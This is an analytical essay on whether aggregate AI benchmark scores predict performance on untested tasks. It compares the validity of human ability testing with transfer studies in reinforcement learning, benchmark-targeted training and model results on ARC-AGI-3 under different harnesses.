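Employers can't test applicants on everything a job might require either. For about a century, many have given applicants a short test of general mental ability and used the score to predict performance in a job the applicant has never done. Psychologists judge these tests by their predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and a later outcome, usually a supervisor's rating of the employee's work.

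*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) gives the best-known estimate of the correlation between general ability test scores and job performance, 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the higher scorer of two random applicants will be the better worker about 67% of the time.

This forecast ranks the two applicants, but a validity of 0.51 doesn't by itself show how well either will do the job. Employers seldom worry about that, because the job was designed for people and others are already doing it. Schmidt and Hunter report that output in skilled jobs has a standard deviation of 32% of the average. An applicant who scores one standard deviation above average on the test should therefore produce about 16% more than the average worker (0.51 × 32%). That estimate depends on records of people who have done the job, and no comparable records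 exist for a task that no AI model has attempted.

### One test for many jobs

Until the late 1970s, most psychologists thought an employer had to validate a test separately in each workplace, because studies of the same test in apparently identical jobs gave very different results. Schmidt and Hunter attribute most of this disagreement to small samples, typically of 40 to 70 employees. If the true correlation between test scores and job performance were 0.25 in every workplace and each study covered 55 people, chance alone would give the results a standard deviation of about 0.13, and roughly one study in forty would find a negative correlation.

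After allowing for such errors, Schmidt and Hunter concluded that validity varied little between workplaces and not much between kinds of job. Psychologists call this validity generalisation. It lets an employer use evidence from jobs that researchers have studied to justify a test for a job they haven't. This is the closest human parallel to forecasting performance on an unbenchmarked task. Most hiring is less similar because it involves a new person in a familiar job.

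The strength of the forecast still depends on the job's complexity:

| Type of job | Validity |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

The headline figure of 0.51 is for the middle group, which covers 62% of American jobs. It comes from John Hunter's analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test. Salgado and Moscoso (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria*, count 425 studies of job performance and 90 of training in Hunter's data. They give the average validity for job performance as 0.45.

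If forecasters knew only that a new job was somewhere on this list, they could expect higher scorers to do better at it, but the correlation could be anywhere from 0.2 to nearly 0.6. Knowing the job's complexity would narrow that range. Complexity ratings are harder to use for AI models because they reflect what people find demanding, and models still struggle with some tasks that people find easy, such as matching furniture parts to the steps in a manual.

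### The dispute over the size of the correlation

Employers see job performance only for the people they hired, whose test scores vary less than those of all applicants. This range restriction lowers the correlation between test scores and performance. Psychologists estimate the correlation among all applicants by inverting the formula for this effect, which requires knowing how much narrower the spread of scores is among workers.

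Hunter didn't have the applicants' scores, so he pooled workers from all the jobs to stand in for them. The standard deviation within a typical job was only 0.67 times that of the pool. In 1989, a National Academy of Sciences panel objected that people who apply for a particular job may differ less from one another than the whole workforce does.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, describe a broader problem that they had set out in a technical paper the year before. About 80% of the studies in this literature tested people who already had the job, usually chosen by some method other than the test. Choosing people by interview narrows the spread of their test scores only to the extent that interview results correlate with test scores. They calculate that the narrowing is large only if this correlation exceeds about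 0.7 and the employer hires no more than a tenth of applicants. They therefore did not correct for this narrowing where they saw no sound basis for doing so, and their estimate of the validity of general ability tests fell to 0.31. A test with that validity picks the better of two applicants about 60% of the time.

The estimated correlation among applicants depends on the ratio of the two spreads. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.31 among workers becomes 0.44 among applicants if we use Hunter's ratio of 0.67, which is close to his average of 0.45. Salgado and Moscoso found a ratio of 0.77 in the technical reports behind Hunter's data. Sackett, Berry and colleagues, in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, adjusted this to 0.86 because applicants for a single job vary about 10% less than the workforce. That ratio gives a correlation of 0.35 among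 applicants. Some of the apparent fall from 0.51 to 0.31 also seems to come from comparing medium-complexity jobs with jobs in general.

Other psychologists think Sackett and colleagues went too far. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, by Oh, Mendoza and Le, argues that having no information about range restriction is a poor reason to assume there is none. They report that ratios for cognitive tests tend to be around 0.70, and would rather use national figures with a suitable reduction than make no correction. They also cite a 1984 review that found similar correlations in studies of current employees and studies of applicants.

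In their reply, Sackett and colleagues point out that the same review reported separately on studies in which employers had used the test to choose whom to hire. The average correlation was 0.26 in those studies, 0.30 when employers tested applicants but ignored the scores, and 0.34 among current employees. This pattern supports their view that restriction is greatest when employers use the test to decide whom to hire. It is a good argument against applying one large correction to every study, but it doesn't show that the right correction is zero. Their 0.31 is probably somewhat low for the older data.

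The same data can also produce higher figures. Salgado and Moscoso describe a 2008 reanalysis that used a different correction, designed for cases where employers select on something other than the test. That correction raised the validity for medium-complexity jobs from 0.50 to 0.62.

Recent studies point to a weaker relationship. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, totaling 40,740 people. The average correlation was 0.16 before corrections and 0.22 after. A correlation of 0.22 would put 57% of pairs in the right order.

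Psychologists disagree about why the figure is lower. Sackett and colleagues suggest that employers now judge performance more broadly, with more weight on teamwork. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, examined 649 correlations from four periods and attribute the decline to rising education. Employers increasingly screen by degree, so applicants for a given occupation have become more alike. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, doubt that there was a decline, because work has grown more complex and ability tests predict best in complex jobs. The debate continues, and several of the critics wrote *In defence of cognitive ability testing* together (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025).

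If Steel and Fariborzi are right, a test can lose much of its predictive power because the people taking it have changed, even if its questions stay the same. Estimates from one generation of AI models could go out of date in the same way, and new generations of models arrive much faster than new generations of people.

Validity also varies between settings. Sackett and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.14 around their average of 0.31, after allowing for chance. About four fifths of settings should therefore have a validity between 0.13 and 0.49, which means the test would put between 54% and 66% of pairs in the right order. This is more variation than Schmidt and Hunter suggest in their account of validity generalisation, but the correlation is still positive in nearly all settings.

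### Training and hands-on work

General ability tests are better at predicting how well people learn a job than at predicting supervisors' ratings. Schmidt and Hunter give a validity of 0.56 for performance in training, with little difference between simple and complex jobs. That figure also relies on Hunter's disputed correction. Sackett and colleagues had not re-examined it by 2023, but when they applied Hunter's method to a newer set of training studies, they found no range restriction.

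Cucina and Hayes provide figures that avoid this problem. They report correlations between four kinds of reasoning test and three measures of performance, corrected only for the unreliability of those measures:

| Reasoning test | Training | Work simulation | Supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Verbal | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Logic-based | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
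| Nonverbal | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Every kind of test except the nonverbal ones predicted training results and simulated work about twice as well as it predicted ratings, so the advantage does not come only from the range-restriction correction.

Cucina and Hayes think supervisors' ratings are a poor measure, since they depend partly on office politics and on how much of the work a supervisor sees. Sackett and colleagues reply that a short observed trial shows what people can do when they try their hardest, while ratings also reflect their day-to-day effort. Both points could apply to AI models. An aggregate score may better predict whether a model can complete a new task under test conditions than whether its users will be satisfied after six months.

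### What specific abilities add

According to Salgado and Moscoso, Schmidt claimed that verbal, numerical and spatial scores add nothing to a forecast once general ability is known. Much of the research behind this view pooled results from many military jobs, and pooling could hide an ability that matters in only a few of them.

One result that Cucina and Hayes cite suggests that the mix of abilities does matter. In a combined analysis of hands-on tests from four branches of the American military, the general qualifying test had a validity of 0.44 (19% of variance explained), while combinations of aptitude tests reached 0.55 (30%). The comparison doesn't isolate specific abilities, though, because a combination may also draw on more questions and measure general ability more accurately. For AI models, Zhu's three factors gave a smaller improvement over a plain average.

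Tests of traits other than ability can add more to predictions of job performance. Integrity tests, which employers use to screen for problems such as theft and fighting, have a validity of 0.41 in Schmidt and Hunter's summary and no correlation with general ability. Combining one with a general ability test, which has a validity of 0.51, gives a validity of √(0.51² + 0.41²), or 0.65. Aggregate capability scores likewise don't measure propensities such as risk-taking.

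In Sackett and colleagues' revised figures, measures closer to the job predict performance better than the general ability test does, so a general score is most useful when nobody can observe the work itself. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions, have a validity of 0.42, and job knowledge tests have 0.40. They also calculated that dropping the ability test from a set of six measures lowers the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old figures, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones.

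### Whether the same reasons apply to AI models

AI models' scores on different tests are positively correlated, as people's are. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models on twelve tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They ask whether the general factor behind these scores reflects intelligence, meaning an ability to solve new problems, or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training.

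A table of scores can't easily show whether a model has intelligence or broad achievement, because either would make it good at many tests at once. The difference matters for unbenchmarked tasks because intelligence should help with any task that requires working something out, whereas achievement should help mainly with tasks that resemble the training. Human tests also measure a mixture of the two, but several facts about people make that mixture a useful guide to how they will do in new work.

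First, people share a biology. An applicant's brain works much like the brains of the people in earlier studies, so a relationship found in one group has a good chance of holding in the next. Language models also resemble one another, since most use closely related designs and learn from overlapping collections of text. But a developer can change the design or training method from one release to the next, while human biology changes far more slowly.

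People also get a broad education. Most applicants have spent years studying reading, arithmetic and many other subjects, so a test of a few skills indicates how much they learned from roughly similar opportunities. Models arguably get an even broader education in their first stage of training, which covers far more subjects than any school, but their later training is more selective. If one developer concentrates on programming and another on conversation, differences between their models partly reflect those choices, which may not matter for a new task.

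The third support is weaker for models than for people. Few people study the exact content of an ability test before applying for a job. A vocabulary test can use 40 words to estimate how many thousands a person knows, but only if the person hasn't memorised those 40. AI developers have strong reasons to train on material that resembles well-known benchmarks, and benchmark questions can end up in the training data by accident. The small gap that Ho and colleagues found between reported and unreported benchmarks doesn't rule out inflated scores, because such training could have raised scores on all popular benchmarks.

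Finally, people learn on the job, and this may be the most important difference. According to Schmidt and Hunter, ability predicts performance mainly because more able people acquire job knowledge faster and end up with more of it. In non-supervisory jobs, the direct effect of ability is only about a fifth as large as its effect through job knowledge, so it makes up about a sixth of the total. If ability no longer helped people gain job knowledge, a validity of 0.31 would fall to roughly 0.05.

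Most AI models don't learn permanently from their work after release, but they can learn from instructions, notes and feedback during a task. Researchers test this with repeated play of unfamiliar games. A model may also start with much of the knowledge a person would have to learn. This helps with accounting rules or a common programming language, which the training text covers thoroughly, but not with an employer's unwritten procedures or a particular client's preferences. The human evidence therefore supports aggregate scores more strongly for jobs whose knowledge is already written down than for jobs a worker has to learn on the spot.

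The analogy still holds in part. The human research shows that agreement among tests can extend to practical work that the tests never sampled. Models' scores on different benchmarks agree so closely that an aggregate score could predict new types of task considerably less well and still be useful. With a correlation of only 0.5, it would predict about as well as Schmidt and Hunter thought ability tests predicted job performance, and human tests with lower correlations have been useful to employers.

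Psychologists can test thousands of separate people and expect the next applicant to be broadly similar. AI models, however, are less independent of one another. A few companies make most of the leading models, and many of the others are modified versions of the same originals, so a large sample may contain less information than its size suggests. With 591 independent models, a correlation of 0.73 would have a standard error of about 0.02. If many were near-copies and the sample was equivalent to only 40 independent models, the standard error would be about 0.07. Even this larger figure applies to future models only if they resemble past ones.

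An exam can also be valid for people but not for models. Designers of human tests usually discard questions that everyone gets right, because these don't help to tell people apart, so their tests rarely check abilities that nearly all adults have. A law exam doesn't test whether candidates can remember what a client told them last week, or notice that two documents on their desk are about different people. An employer can safely assume that a person who passes can do both. A model could pass without being able to do either, and would then fail at ordinary legal work.

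## Why benchmark scores rise together

An aggregate score can predict performance on a new type of task only if whatever makes benchmark scores rise together also affects that task. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores rise together, which he calls "deep" and "contingent". They lead to very different forecasts for a task that no developer has trained a model to do.

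### The deep and contingent accounts

On the deep account, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. On the contingent account, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for progress in all of them.

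Burnham gives an example of each. DeepMind's AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, trained to predict the next word of ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

An imaginary example shows why ordinary tables of benchmark scores can't tell the two accounts apart. Three developers, each with a bigger budget than the last, release models A, B and C:

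| Model | Mathematics | Coding | New task (deep account) | New task (contingent account) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| C | 70 | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The mathematics and coding scores could both come from one ability that grows with the budget (the deep account), or from separate mathematics and coding projects, if richer developers spent more on both (the contingent account). The two benchmarks have a correlation of 1 either way, so only results on the new task, which nobody trained for, can distinguish the accounts. The aggregate score orders the models correctly on that task if the deep account is right, but is useless for predicting their order if the contingent account is right.

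Developers may still train models for tasks that have no public benchmark. A developer might train a model to process insurance claims, for example, because insurers will pay for it. If richer developers do more of this training, aggregate scores would predict which model handles claims best even if the contingent account is right. The accounts' predictions differ most for work that developers have neither measured nor trained for.

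Zhu still found one dominant factor after adjusting for release date. That factor could reflect differences in funding, because a company with more money than its rivals could buy more progress in every area in the same month.

If a single ability underlies benchmark scores, one possibility suggested in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is that it is the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. Epoch AI also points out that its capability index was highly correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, until models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure. This is weak evidence for a single underlying ability, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, which developers train models for heavily.

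### What the Claude models add

Burnham's component analysis slightly supports the contingent account. Besides a general component that explained about half the variance, Burnham found a weak second component that distinguishes Claude models from others. Its largest positive weights were on a simulated office job (0.42), two tests of operating a desktop computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33). Its largest negative weights were on two tests of vision (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five lowest-scoring models on this component were all from OpenAI.

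Anthropic has concentrated on models that write software as agents, but that work didn't make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. It should have if a single ability improved performance on every task. Burnham sees this as a possible sign that transfer between tasks is limited, but he doesn't consider it strong evidence.

Burnham is right to be cautious. Many scores were missing, and he filled the gaps using the five most similar models, which could exaggerate the resemblance between models from the same company. The component also describes only relative strengths, so training on coding could greatly improve a model's mathematics and still improve its coding more. But Epoch AI later found that Claude's coding advantage persisted across most generations, so the pattern is unlikely to be just noise.

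Burnham thinks developers' spending may be better evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised training data, including simulated tasks for particular industries, which they would have less reason to do if any good training improved everything. But he acknowledges that they might do this even if training on one task transfers well to others.

### Training on one type of task and testing on others

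Experiments can measure transfer directly. Most of the recent ones use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to reuse the approaches that worked.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small open models in five simulated environments (an online shop, a search engine, a crafting game, a household and a grid world), one at a time. Scores in the training environment rose by 15 to 79 points, averaging 51 for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one. Scores in the other four environments rose by an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points, so less than a tenth of the improvement carried over.

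Individual results varied widely around these averages. Of the 40 scores in environments a model hadn't trained in, 28 rose and 12 fell. Learning to use the search engine raised the larger model's score in the shop by 18 points, apparently because both tasks require writing good queries and picking out relevant details. But training in the grid world lowered its shop score from 29 to 10. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

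*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reported worse results. In experiments with a model already trained on examples from three of four environments, reinforcement learning in any one of the four lowered the model's success rate in all of the other three. On average, success rose by 36 percentage points in the training environment and fell by about 4 in the others. Part of the fall was probably the model forgetting its earlier training.

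The similarity between tasks did not predict these effects well. Success in a simulated laboratory, which works much like the simulated household, fell from 18% to 10% after household training, but only to 13% after training on a box-pushing puzzle. Adding irrelevant details to the model's training inputs generally improved its results in other environments, perhaps because it had to learn to pick out what mattered.

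Transfer looks much better between mathematics and coding. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 prompts. One version trained on mathematics problems, with an automatic checker scoring its answers. Another trained on chat requests, with scores from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

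| Test | Before training | After mathematics | After chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The mathematics problems involved almost no programming, yet they raised the programming score by 24 points. They raised the conversation score less than half as much as the chat requests did. The deep account therefore fits the results for mathematics and programming quite well, but not those for conversation.

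Other studies have found less transfer. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on mathematics, coding or both gained 11 points on mathematics and 6 on coding, but nothing on tasks that depend on knowledge. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that mathematics training helped with puzzles but often made coding worse, which conflicts with Yin and colleagues' result. Transfer also depends on what the models are trained on. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that training on questions about tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, while the same amount of mathematics training improved it by 5.0.

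These experiments contradict both accounts in their pure form. Mathematics training improved programming by 24 points, so abilities aren't completely separate. But practice in a grid world made a model worse at shopping, which wouldn't happen if one ability governed everything.

However, these experiments may understate transfer in leading models. They mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and often trained them on a single narrow set of tasks. They also started from models already trained on vast amounts of text, and that earlier training may be the main source of any general ability.

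### Signs of wider transfer in leading models

A robotics experiment suggests that general improvements to a model can help with tasks its developer hasn't targeted. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 466* the company's attempts to have Claude operate a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks on its own. By May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 completed all but one in under ten minutes. Anthropic says it made no concerted effort to improve its models' robotics skills. However, much of the work was probably programming, which Anthropic does train for.

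MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, tests transfer between programming languages. A model has to write a program that produces exactly the same output as an existing one, including on hidden tests. It can run the original program and read its documentation, but can't see its source code. For the leaderboard described in *MirrorCode*, models generally write each program once in Go, a mainstream language, and once in Ada, which has much less training material. Epoch AI says models do nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones.

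If developers had to train models on each language separately, we would expect a large gap. Much of what models learn about programming evidently doesn't depend on the language. But the rest of the task is the same in Go and Ada, and the model can check its code against the visible tests as it works, which helps it correct mistakes in an unfamiliar language. The result is good evidence of transfer to a new language, but much weaker evidence of transfer to a new type of task.

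Models may also have memorised some of the original programs, since these are open source. Epoch AI found that models succeeded on some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, so memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the results.

### How training towards a benchmark raises the aggregate

According to the blogger shash42 in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, developers can now train for a benchmark with only a description of its questions, because they can pay people to write similar ones or have a language model generate them.

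Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that training a model on a benchmark's test questions raised its score little more than training it on other questions from the same benchmark. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on the official training questions and another on the test questions, then gave both copies the test. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare questions, their larger model scored 52.2% before training, 75.2% after training on the training questions and 75.6% after training on the test questions. On MATH, both copies scored 74.0%.

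Keeping the test questions secret would therefore have prevented almost none of the improvement. This may be because reinforcement learning mostly changes how a model approaches a kind of question, rather than teaching it particular answers. When Chen and colleagues instead trained the model to copy correct answers, the version that had seen the test scored 64% on MATH, compared with 24% for the version that had not.

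Such gains don't necessarily extend far. Chen and colleagues also trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of other problems, sorted by how similar they were in meaning to the training problems. The larger model gained 7.25 points on the most similar group and lost 2.5 on the least similar. With 80 problems per group, that loss is only two problems. But the smaller model showed the same steady decline, from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75.

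Developers can target benchmarks even in the first stage of training. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions.

Training on material that resembles benchmarks can mislead a forecaster. Suppose an aggregate score is the average of ten benchmarks, and a developer trains on material resembling four of them, which raises each of the four by 15 points. The aggregate rises by 6 points. If none of the improvement carries over to an untested task, the forecast for that task rises while performance stays the same. If every developer does this equally, the forecast might still rank the models correctly, though it would be too high for all of them. If only one developer does it, the forecast could rank its model above better ones.

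Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving every model the same preparation before a test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment in which models practised each benchmark through reinforcement learning. Two mathematics benchmarks that had ranked the models differently then ranked them much more similarly, so some of the original disagreement came from how familiar each model was with each test. This supports the deep account, but the evidence covers only two tests of the same subject.

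### Training in many areas at once

Training in enough different areas may produce skills that carry over to new ones. Epoch AI mentions the idea of a "GPT-3 moment for RL" (reinforcement learning), named after the 2020 language model that could do many tasks without specific training. On this view, developers at first have to train models for each area separately, but eventually models improve in some areas without that training.

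Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, tested how far such training carries over. They took mathematical problems with known solutions, such as how much stock to order, and turned them into simulated workplaces. The model had to find out the facts and then make a series of decisions. A simple default strategy earned a score of 0, and the best possible one earned 1. After training on three families of problem, the model improved on all eleven families in the test:

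| Test problems | Average gain |
|---|---|
| New examples from the three training families | 0.56 |
| Other families of optimisation problem | 0.63 |
| Families with different kinds of decisions or information | 0.24 and 0.16 |

Before training, the model could already do the mathematics in five families of problem. It scored 0.96 when it saw everything written out, but only 0.20 when it had to act in the simulated workplace. Training raised the second score to 0.82. The model seems to have learned to gather information and plan ahead, which would help with many other tasks. The low starting score is also a reason for forecasters to be cautious, because the model did poorly when it had to act on the same kinds of problem it solved almost perfectly when they were written out.

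The model also improved on outside benchmarks. It gained 2.8 points on tests of calling software functions, and its average closing balance in a simulated online business more than tripled, although that average came from only five runs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside benchmarks after training on tasks from a collection of about 1,000 artificial environments. Like the training, these outside tests mostly involved using software tools.

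The kind of variety in training matters as well as the amount. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between giving a model more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and environments with new rules. In a robotics experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training with one object in a wider range of scenes improved success in unseen scenes by more than 30 percentage points. But with one of the two training methods, the robot remained worse at handling unseen objects than it had been before training.

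It is unclear how quickly the benefits of variety run out. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that increasing the number of training environments from 50 to 75 helped more than increasing it from 75 to 85, and interprets this as diminishing returns. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a smaller gain even without diminishing returns.

If this intermediate view is right, an aggregate score should predict performance well on new combinations of skills that developers already train, and less well on tasks further from the training. A forecaster would need to know how far a given task is from the training, but developers don't publish enough about their data to work this out. Burnham sees the same obstacle to testing the deep account with an unusual benchmark, because outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmark designers have tried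 to avoid this problem by inventing new games, or by drawing puzzles from a game they refuse to name.

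## Results on tasks built to be unfamiliar

The first results on an invented or obscure task come closest to directly testing whether an aggregate score predicts performance on an unbenchmarked type of task. In the most informative case so far, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better on a set of games than its aggregate score suggested.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. To keep the games varied, the designers treated two as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

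The score depends on how many actions a model needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model finishes it in *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a small, capped bonus for beating the person. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

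This formula gives very little credit for partial success. A model would score 25% if it finished every level using twice as many actions as a person. It would score (1/3)² × 1/15, or 0.7%, if it passed only the first level of each five-level game and used three times as many actions as a person.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on ARC-AGI-3, at 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.4%, GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1%. People could solve every game in the sense that at least two of the ten who tried it finished, which was the designers' condition for keeping a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used to rank models.

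Anyone who expected these models to manage simple games because they were already strong at programming and mathematics would have been badly wrong. They would have misjudged how hard the games were for the models, because they had to guess that from how hard people found them.

The March results barely tested the forecast of how the models would rank. The first and last of the four models were 0.4 percentage points apart on 55 games, about a fifth of the credit for a single game. With scores so close to zero, the models' order was poor evidence for or against the aggregate score as a predictor.

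### An index that barely moved

By September, scores on ARC-AGI-3 had spread out enough to compare models properly. The Artificial Analysis index does not include ARC-AGI-3, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 among the inputs to the ECI but not ARC-AGI-3. Results on these games therefore did not contribute to either aggregate score.

OpenAI reported scores of 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use when Astra came out. It also listed Claude Opus 5 at 63.1, which matches the 63 that Artificial Analysis (2026) had published in August. The table below adds the models' results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of static grid puzzles from the designers of ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness.

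| Model | Artificial Analysis index | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 95.0% | 62.7% |

Astra scored eight times as high as Sol and twice as high as Opus 5, although the index suggested it would do about as well as Sol and slightly worse than Opus 5. ARC-AGI-2 scores correctly ranked Astra first, but they were all within five points of each other and put Sol ahead of Opus 5.

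We can measure the miss using the two-model method for estimating difficulty and slope. If we treat the index as a measure of capability, a line through Sol and Opus 5 predicts a score of about 10% for Astra.

Artificial Analysis then revised its index twice within days of Astra's launch. It reported that the first revision increased Astra's lead over Sol to 4 points. By 9 September, the lead was 6 points, with Astra on 53, Opus 5 on 51 and Sol on 47 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With these figures, the same calculation predicts 49% for Astra, much closer to the actual 62.7%.

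The new index scored the same models on different tests. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, where Astra had little room to improve on Sol's 94.6%. It added harder tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it found Astra 19 points ahead of Sol. None of the added tests was an unfamiliar game, but they were hard enough to show Astra's improvement. The old index probably failed at least partly because it included tests that the leading models had nearly mastered.

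This is only suggestive. Artificial Analysis had planned the changes for months, but a forecaster at Astra's launch would have had only the old index. Three models are too few to establish a relationship. The revised scores are whole numbers, so rounding alone could put the prediction anywhere from 37% to 69%. Opus 5 also played the games at high effort, at least one step below the maximum setting used for its index score.

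Astra's improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would also have been hard to predict from the ECI. With Epoch AI's estimated slope for ARC-AGI, raising a score from 7.8% to 62.7% would take about 14 ECI points. GPT-5 (150) and Astra (166) are only 16 points apart, and Sol is a much later model than GPT-5, so it is probably much closer to Astra. Either ARC-AGI-3 has a much steeper slope than ARC-AGI, or Astra is unusually good at its games.

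A steep slope is plausible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* notes that leading models tend to play a game about as efficiently as people once they understand its rules. If understanding is nearly all-or-nothing and the games are similarly hard to work out, a modest improvement in reasoning could let a model succeed at many games it had been failing. Squaring the efficiency score would make the rise steeper.

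Extrapolating from earlier scores on the games worked better than using either index. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that scores had risen from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for Sol in about three months, and that models would master the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra did so in September, at least with one of the two harnesses. But this method requires results from several earlier models.

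### How much the harness mattered

Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation changed the harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it writes. The alternative harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI's products do. With this harness and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

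OpenAI had already found a similar effect with Sol. The standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but these scores come from different harnesses. Astra is still far ahead when both models use the standard harness (62.7% to 7.8%) and when both have their reasoning preserved (99.9% to 38.3%), although Sol's 38.3% is for the easier public games.

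The ranking of Sol and Opus 5 is less certain. Opus 5 won easily under the standard harness, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI put Sol ahead using OpenAI's own settings. The ARC Prize Foundation replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons between companies fair, which is a good reason to use one for a leaderboard. A business choosing a model would care more about how each one performs with the memory features it would have in practice.

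Reasoning effort also made a large difference under the standard harness. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, but 35.2% with reasoning turned off. When the harness preserved reasoning, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes researchers' concern that developers re-run tests under different conditions to get better scores, and OpenAI does report the best score from any effort setting. Choosing the best of the six settings could account for about three points of the 99.9% result, far less than the difference made by changing the harness.

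The harness also complicates earlier explanations of why models failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and found that models often noticed what an action did without working out the rules of the game. They also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Frogger. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then failed the second level, which required understanding it. OpenAI's result with Sol suggests that forgetting caused some of these apparent reasoning failures, since a model that has to work out the game again at every move will struggle to build on what it learned.

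A harness can help a lot with one game and not at all with another. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around a few public games, then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another. A forecast for a new task therefore has to specify the harness as well as the model, and an aggregate score doesn't indicate how much a particular harness will help.

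### Learning a board game

Epoch AI's benchmark EBR-bench tests whether models improve with practice. Models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. The game relies mostly on cards, so weak vision should matter little. The section Epoch AI uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through.

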